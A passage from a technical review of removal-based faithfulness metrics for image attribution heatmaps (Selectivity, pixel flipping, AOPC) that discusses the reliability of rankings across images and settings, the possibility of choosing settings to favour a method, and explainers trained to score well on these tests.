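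Version 0.3.0 of the library changed the default rescaling of heatmaps because the old rule treated positive and negative scores differently, which can change the ranking of regions. Suppose one region has pixel scores of 6 and −2, and another has 3 and 0. Their sums are 4 and 3, so the first region ranks higher. Dividing positive scores by 6 and negative scores by 2 changes the sums to 0 and 0.5, so the second region ranks higher. Dividing all scores by 6 keeps the original order.

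Version 0.6.0 made pixel flipping and four other metrics faster by processing images in batches. The release notes do not list Region Perturbation or Selectivity among these metrics, so pixel flipping may still be more convenient for large collections.

### Selectivity in papers from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* used Quantus to run Selectivity and pixel flipping on a vision transformer. In this paper, lower scores are better on both tests. The table shows five of the methods, with settings chosen by how well the heatmaps matched object outlines. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP and TIBAV were designed for transformers.

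| Attribution method | Selectivity | Pixel flipping, first 20% |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ | 4.45 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 4.58 | 6.43 |
| TIBAV | 4.91 | 7.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.03 | 7.02 |
| Plain gradient | 6.03 | 8.08 |

The two tests rank different methods first, and they also reverse the order of TIBAV and SmoothGrad. This comparison cannot separate the effect of using patches from that of the stopping point, because the pixel-flipping score covers only the first fifth of the run.

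A Selectivity score of 4.45 is also hard to interpret without the number of patches. If the output is a probability and the area function counts each removal as one unit of width, the average probability along the curve would be about 0.3 with 16 patches and 0.006 with 784.

*Hidden Monotonicity* describes Selectivity as perturbing pixels "smoothly instead of masking". This differs from the original definition and from the Quantus documentation, which describes setting patches to black. The paper mostly uses Quantus's recommended defaults, so its experiments may well have used black patches, but a reader who took the description literally might use blur instead.

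The same paper includes a random heatmap as a control, and it does surprisingly well. On VGG-16, its Selectivity score is 3.57 (lower is better), ahead of Integrated Gradients (4.84), occlusion (5.21) and Grad-CAM++ (5.96), a variant of Grad-CAM. But in pixel flipping, Integrated Gradients beats the random heatmap, scoring 1.85 against 1.59 over the first 20% of pixels (higher is better). The random heatmap's advantage on Selectivity may come partly from the extra edges around scattered patches. Without this control, a reader might have taken Integrated Gradients' Selectivity score as evidence that it had found the important regions.

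*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* applies Selectivity to 32 tables, although the Quantus documentation restricts the test to images unless the user adapts it. The researchers therefore reshaped each row into an image format, with one feature per pixel. Neighbouring columns in a table need not be related, so larger patches would make little sense. With one feature per region, the test is the same as pixel flipping.

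Replacing a feature also means something different in a table. The researchers turned each categorical feature into several columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Replacing the 1 with 0 produces a row that has no category for that feature, which the model never saw in training, while replacing a 0 with 0 changes nothing. The replacement value therefore also matters for tables, but the colour names in Quantus are little help in choosing one.

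### What a report should state

For someone else to reproduce a score from either test, a paper has to state:

- the software and its version, or the code;
- the network, the images and how the researchers prepared them, and whether the heatmaps explain the predicted or the labelled class;
- how they combined the colour channels of each heatmap, whether they kept negative scores, and how they rescaled the result;
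- the size and shape of the regions, their position, and the treatment of overlaps and edges;
- the rule that turns pixel scores into region scores, and the order of tied regions;
- the replacement, with its numerical value, and the number of repetitions if it is random;
- the order of removal, the number of regions removed and the share of the image they cover;
- whether the curve shows a logit, a probability or accuracy;
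- the formula for the score, including whether it uses outputs or falls, whether it counts the intact image, what it divides by, and whether higher or lower is better;
- the score of a random heatmap under the same settings. DFKI's catalogue of metrics also lists edge detectors as a comparison.

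## How far the rankings of attribution methods can be trusted

Average scores from a removal test can separate attribution methods that differ a lot. When methods score similarly, their order often depends on the images, what replaces the removed pixels, or how many pixels are removed per step. Some methods from 2026 are trained to produce heatmaps that score well on these tests, so a good score is less informative about them.

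### Do different images give the same ranking?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing: whether examiners who score the same candidates agree. Here, each image is an examiner and the attribution methods are the candidates. If the test is consistent, the methods should rank in about the same order on most images.

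They trained a small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. They computed heatmaps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: gradient sensitivity, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores) and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. An edge detector served as a control. The test replaced up to 100 pixels, one at a time, with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours, and measured the fall in the class probability with AOPC.

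Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the images agree on the ranking:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if the images disagree systematically.

| Removal order and number of pixels | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
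|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat agreement values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. That value is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low under MoRF on most images. Among the four real attribution methods, agreement reached only 0.37.

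These numbers are easier to interpret if we consider only two methods. If method A beats method B on a share p of the images, two randomly chosen images give opposite rankings with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². An alpha of 0.65 means that the better method wins on 90% of the images. An alpha of 0.48 corresponds to 85%, 0.37 to 80% and 0.13 to 68%. The experiment compared more than two methods, so these percentages are only a guide. But at alphas between 0.37 and 0.13, always using the method with the best average would give the worse heatmap, according to the test, for about a fifth to a third of the images.

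Alpha may be low because the test is noisy or because different methods are better for different images. Alpha alone cannot show which, so it does not establish Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion that the test is unreliable. Switching the replacement from the mean colour to random colours lowered alpha from 0.48 to 0.22, although the heatmaps and the images stayed the same. This is stronger evidence of noise. Samek and colleagues repeated the removal ten times with new random colours and averaged the results, which should reduce this part of the disagreement.

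### What averaging over many images can settle

The average ranking of methods can be stable even when the ranking differs from image to image. A method that wins on 68% of all images has a better than 99% chance of winning on most of 50 randomly chosen ones. If it wins on only 55%, the chance falls to about 70%, so smaller leads need more images to confirm.

Tomsett and colleagues averaged AOPC over 10,000 images, so chance had little effect on the means, and their confidence intervals are barely visible in the plots. The ranking still changed with the replacement colour. Gradient times input came first with the mean colour, while DeepSHAP came first with random colours. Gradient sensitivity tied with deep Taylor decomposition in one case and beat it in the other. Using more images would have made each ranking more precise without resolving the conflict between them.

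Removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF) reversed the ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradient times input scored worst. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. First, maps that resemble edges give low scores to large areas of even colour, so LeRF starts by replacing those areas with the mean colour, which removes little information. Second, gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to evidence against the class, so LeRF removes that evidence first, which should raise the output. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so their output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, both methods did better than a random order.

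The average also depends on which classes are in the test set. Heatmaps for frogs, for example, generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than heatmaps for other classes.

### Choosing settings that change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much a researcher could influence a comparison by choosing among settings that are all common in the literature. They compared LRP, Saliency (a gradient method) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from many partly covered copies of the image). The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet.

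The experiments varied three settings. Each step removed 14, 28 or 56 pixels from the small images, and 112, 224 or 448 from the photographs. The replacement was normally distributed noise, uniform noise or blur. The heatmaps were either rescaled beforehand or left as they were. This gives 18 combinations per dataset. Every run continued until the whole image had changed, and the score was the area under the curve, with lower scores being better.

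On MNIST, changing only the replacement was enough to change the winner:

| Replacement | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. A paper that reported only one of these rows could recommend either LRP or Saliency, depending on the row, and still follow the field's conventions.

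Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 combinations for settings that favoured a chosen method over its competitors. On the chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
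| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

On ImageNet, saliency had the best score in all four published comparisons, but its lead over the other two methods was less than 1% in one of them.

They also tuned the settings for each method separately, which lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the score appears to add up the outputs over the steps, and a digit takes 28 steps in groups of 28 pixels but only 14 in groups of 56. Doubling the group size would therefore roughly halve the area even if the curve kept its shape. The reversals in the tables do not have this problem, because the methods in each row use the same settings.

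A more recent reversal appears in *Learn to Rank*, which compares two methods on the same vision transformer. TIS removes sets of tokens to find the important ones, while MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image. TIS led by 0.496 to 0.456 on the insertion score minus the deletion score, averaged over three replacements and 50,000 photographs. When the paper repeated the test with the protocol of MDA's developers, MDA led by 0.624 to 0.565. That protocol uses 5,000 photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, with black as the replacement for deletion and blur for insertion.

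### Averaging the ranks over many settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank as a protection against selective settings. The tester runs every combination in an agreed set, ranks the methods each time, and averages the ranks:

r = (1/|A|) · Σ_{a ∈ A} R(a)/M.

Here A is the set of combinations, |A| is their number, M is the number of methods, and R(a) is a method's rank under combination a, counting from 0 for the lowest area. A lower result is better.

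In the two MNIST rows above, Saliency ranks 0 with noise and 1 with blur, so its mean resilience rank is (0 + 1)/2/3, or about 0.17. LRP ranks 2 and 0 and gets 0.33, while KernelSHAP ranks 1 and 2 and gets 0.50. Saliency is best over these two settings, but over the full set for MNIST, LRP came first with 0.22 and Saliency last with 0.41. The mean resilience rank therefore still depends partly on which settings the researcher chooses.

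Across all four datasets, LRP had a mean resilience rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. With three methods, the formula gives values from 0 to 0.67, and a method that came first, second and third equally often would average 0.33. LRP and KernelSHAP were only slightly better than that, and the difference between them is small compared with the standard deviations of their ranks, which were 0.14 for LRP and 0.31 for KernelSHAP.

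Averaging ranks also ignores the size of each lead. A lead of half a percent counts as much as one of 30%, so many tiny differences can outweigh a few large ones. On ImageNet, Saliency had the best score in every published comparison but the worst mean rank, so it must have done worse under many of the other settings.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 448, 224 or 112 steps, depending on the group size. Testing all 18 combinations takes 4,704 network runs per photograph and attribution method, compared with 224 for the common starting settings. If rescaling leaves the pixels in the same order, it cannot change the area under the curve, apart from chance differences in the noise, so half of the combinations repeat the other half and are unnecessary.

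Symmetric relevance gain is a cheaper way to make rankings more stable, since it needs only the two removal orders.

### From scattered pixels to regions

Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels, and Wickstrøm and colleagues removed groups of similarly ranked pixels, which can lie anywhere in the image. Neither study removed contiguous regions, so their exact figures do not apply to Region Perturbation or Selectivity.

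Tomsett and colleagues point out that one pixel covers 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, close to the 0.16% that a 9 by 9 square covers in a photograph. But unlike removing single pixels, removing whole squares avoids scattered changes and averages out noise in the heatmap. Both effects could make the ranking of methods more consistent across images than it was in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

Rankings also depend on the settings when whole regions are removed, as Blücher and colleagues found with MoRF. The difference between random colours and the mean colour in the CIFAR-10 experiment resembles a difference between the two tests, since Region Perturbation originally used noise and Selectivity used black.

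Region Perturbation and Selectivity give nearly the same ranking when their settings match, so how often they disagree depends on the settings being compared. Results from Tomsett and colleagues give an idea of how much the replacement alone can matter. For each method, they computed the rank correlation across the test images between AOPC with random colours and AOPC with the mean colour. It was 0.77 for DeepSHAP, 0.71 for gradient times input, 0.62 for gradient sensitivity, 0.58 for deep Taylor decomposition and 0.57 for the edge detector. A method that did well on an image with one replacement thus tended to do well on it with the other, but with many exceptions. Different stopping points would add to the disagreement.

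### Comparing removal tests with other metrics

Removal tests can also conflict with other measures of faithfulness. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 photographs with digits pasted onto them. They used two tests, pixel flipping and Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the summed scores of removed pixels with the fall in the model's output. The plain gradient ranked first on one test and last on the other.

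Tomsett and colleagues found similar conflicts using a measure that removes each pixel on its own from the intact image and correlates the fall in output with the pixel's score. Across images, this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 with AOPC under MoRF, depending on the attribution method. Some disagreement is reasonable, because removing pixels individually misses evidence that other pixels duplicate.

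Since nobody knows the correct heatmap, Hedström and colleagues' framework, MetaQuantus, tests how each metric responds to changes in the image or the network's weights, rather than trying to establish which metric is right. The metric's results should hardly change when the change is so small that the prediction stays the same, but should change clearly when it is disruptive. A metric that fails either check is a poor basis for a ranking, though a metric can pass both and still consistently measure the wrong thing.

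The same caution applies to Krippendorff's alpha. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used it to check a test that does not remove any part of the image. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on those two. With a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.71 for mosaics of ImageNet photographs and 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars. With a VGG network, it stayed below 0.6.

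These values are higher than those for the removal tests, but the studies compared different attribution methods, and rankings tend to be more consistent across images when the methods differ more in quality. Fresz and colleagues also note that a heatmap whose only relevant pixel is in the right photograph would get a perfect score. Such a heatmap would be useless as an explanation even if the test consistently ranked it first.

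The kind of image also matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten metrics on satellite and aerial images. These include IROF, the superpixel test, but not Region Perturbation or Selectivity. In one image, painting a black rectangle over part of the farmland raised the network's output for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. When they removed the pixels of a farmland image in order, most relevant first, the output was still 0.98 after 10%, 0.64 after 50% and 0.31 after 90%.

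Farmland looks much the same everywhere, so after some fields are removed, the rest still contain enough evidence for the class. A small built-up area in the same image would lose its evidence after a few steps. Any test that removes regions therefore gives better scores to heatmaps for small classes, even if the heatmaps for large classes are just as faithful. This matters less when two methods explain the same class in the same image, but if both curves are flat, the test can barely distinguish the methods. Klotz and colleagues found that metrics based on small input changes or on randomising the network were more stable than the faithfulness metrics.

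### Heatmaps trained to score well

If a removal test measures what makes a good heatmap, it makes sense to train a network to produce heatmaps that do well on it. But the test depends on the order of the pixels. A slight change in one pixel's score either leaves the order unchanged or makes two pixels swap places, so the test score has no useful gradient for training. Two methods from 2026 solve this by replacing the ranking with a smooth approximation.

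Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, start from the insertion curve. Its area is the average output over all possible numbers of visible pixels:

area = (1/d) · Σ_{k=1}^{d} f(image with only its top k pixels visible),

where d is the number of pixels. They do not calculate every term during training. Instead, they draw a few random values of k for each image and train a second network, which reads the classifier's internal signals, to choose the pixels that keep the output high. The hidden pixels become black, blurred or noisy at random. The classifier itself does not change.

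The resulting method, Ra-NEM, had the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score across four classifiers, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16. Unlike RISE, Ra-NEM does not test changes to the image it explains, and Møller and colleagues suspect that it therefore sometimes highlights the wrong area.

*Learn to Rank* presents AHA, which trains an explainer on deletion and insertion together. Ranking individual pixels during training could teach the explainer to exploit fine patterns that the classifier is oddly sensitive to, so AHA ranks squares between 8 and 32 pixels wide, in a grid whose size and position change at every training step. This amounts to training on something very close to Region Perturbation and Selectivity. Optionally, a few further training steps adapt the explainer to a single test image.

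Both methods find orders that score well. It is harder to tell whether they explain the classifier better, because an order can also lower the output by exploiting the classifier's reaction to strange images. The papers therefore include further checks, but most are close to the training objective. In one, Ra-NEM had to remove only 16.8% of an image on average to change a ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this check is nearly the same as the deletion test and uses the same black replacement. Ra-NEM also stayed ahead on a ConvNeXt network when the test used other replacements. However, its lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur, and its training had included both.

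AHA's results on ROAD are somewhat more independent, because ROAD fills removed regions from neighbouring pixels, a replacement that AHA did not train with. The difference between the LeRF and MoRF scores was 0.555 for AHA without refinement, 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. AHA therefore still led, although only slightly over TIS.

Møller and colleagues also randomised the classifier's weights and found almost no correlation between the Ra-NEM heatmaps from before and after (0.051). This shows that the heatmaps depend on the classifier. But Ra-NEM's explainer takes the classifier's internal signals as input, so randomising the weights would probably change the heatmaps even if the explainer had learned little about how the classifier makes its predictions.

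The most informative check in *Learn to Rank* uses a classifier with a known fault. The researchers added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and trained an existing classifier further on these images. Its accuracy on sunglasses images with the circle rose to 100%. They then explained its decisions with an AHA explainer trained on the original classifier. Without refinement, the heatmap highlighted the usual features of sunglasses but not the circle. Over five refinement steps, the relevance shifted to the circle.

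This is evidence that optimising the order for a particular image can reveal what a classifier uses, but it comes from only one class and one very conspicuous shortcut. The first heatmap also shows that a trained explainer can mislead, by highlighting where the evidence for a class usually is even when the classifier being explained relies on something else.

An experiment with two vision transformers raises the same concern. An AHA explainer trained for one of them scored 0.650 on the other, measured by insertion minus deletion. This beat MDA, which scored 0.624 even though it optimises the order for each image using the second transformer itself. An explainer trained for the second transformer scored 0.715. *Learn to Rank* attributes the good transfer to both networks relying on similar evidence. That is plausible, but it also means that an explainer can score well without much information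 about the particular network.

Even a perfect optimiser may not find one ranking that is best at every stage. Suppose region R3 alone gives an output of 0.5, more than any other single region, and R1 and R2 together give 1, more than any other pair. No ranking can put R3 first and also have R1 and R2 as its top two. Møller and colleagues call the assumption that this never happens monotonicity, and concede that it is unrealistic for many models. When it fails, the training has to trade off performance at different points on the curve.

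### Better overlap is not better faithfulness

A heatmap can visibly improve without becoming more faithful. For example, Akter and colleagues compared an ordinary brain-tumour classifier with one trained for consistent heatmaps. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in 27.2% of the images with the ordinary classifier and 36.0% with the other. The share of relevance inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

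The removal tests did not show a matching improvement. The insertion score rose from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score got worse and IROF stayed the same. The differences in the removal scores are also too small to show that faithfulness fell. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report overlap and faithfulness separately.

Only 3.2% of the ordinary classifier's relevance lay inside pituitary tumours, yet images of these tumours had by far the best deletion score (0.07) and IROF score (0.91) of the three tumour types. The classifier may have relied on tissue outside the tumour, and the heatmaps may have shown this correctly. Earlier research had found that other parts of these scans reveal the type of tumour. But these images also had the lowest insertion score, at 0.43. Alternatively, the classifier may have given this class a low probability whenever an image was damaged,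 in which case almost any heatmap would have done well on deletion.

*Learn to Rank* reports a similar disagreement between measures on another vision transformer. MDA's heatmaps matched the outlines of objects best, with an overlap of 0.702, followed by AHA without refinement (0.667) and TIS (0.586). Insertion minus deletion gave the reverse order, with TIS at 0.439, AHA at 0.418 and MDA at 0.397. The two comparisons used different images, so the reversal may not be exact on a common set.

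Overlap can also be meaningless. Klotz and colleagues point out that when a forest fills an aerial image, every pixel belongs to the class, so any heatmap, even a random one, has all its highest-scoring pixels in the right place.
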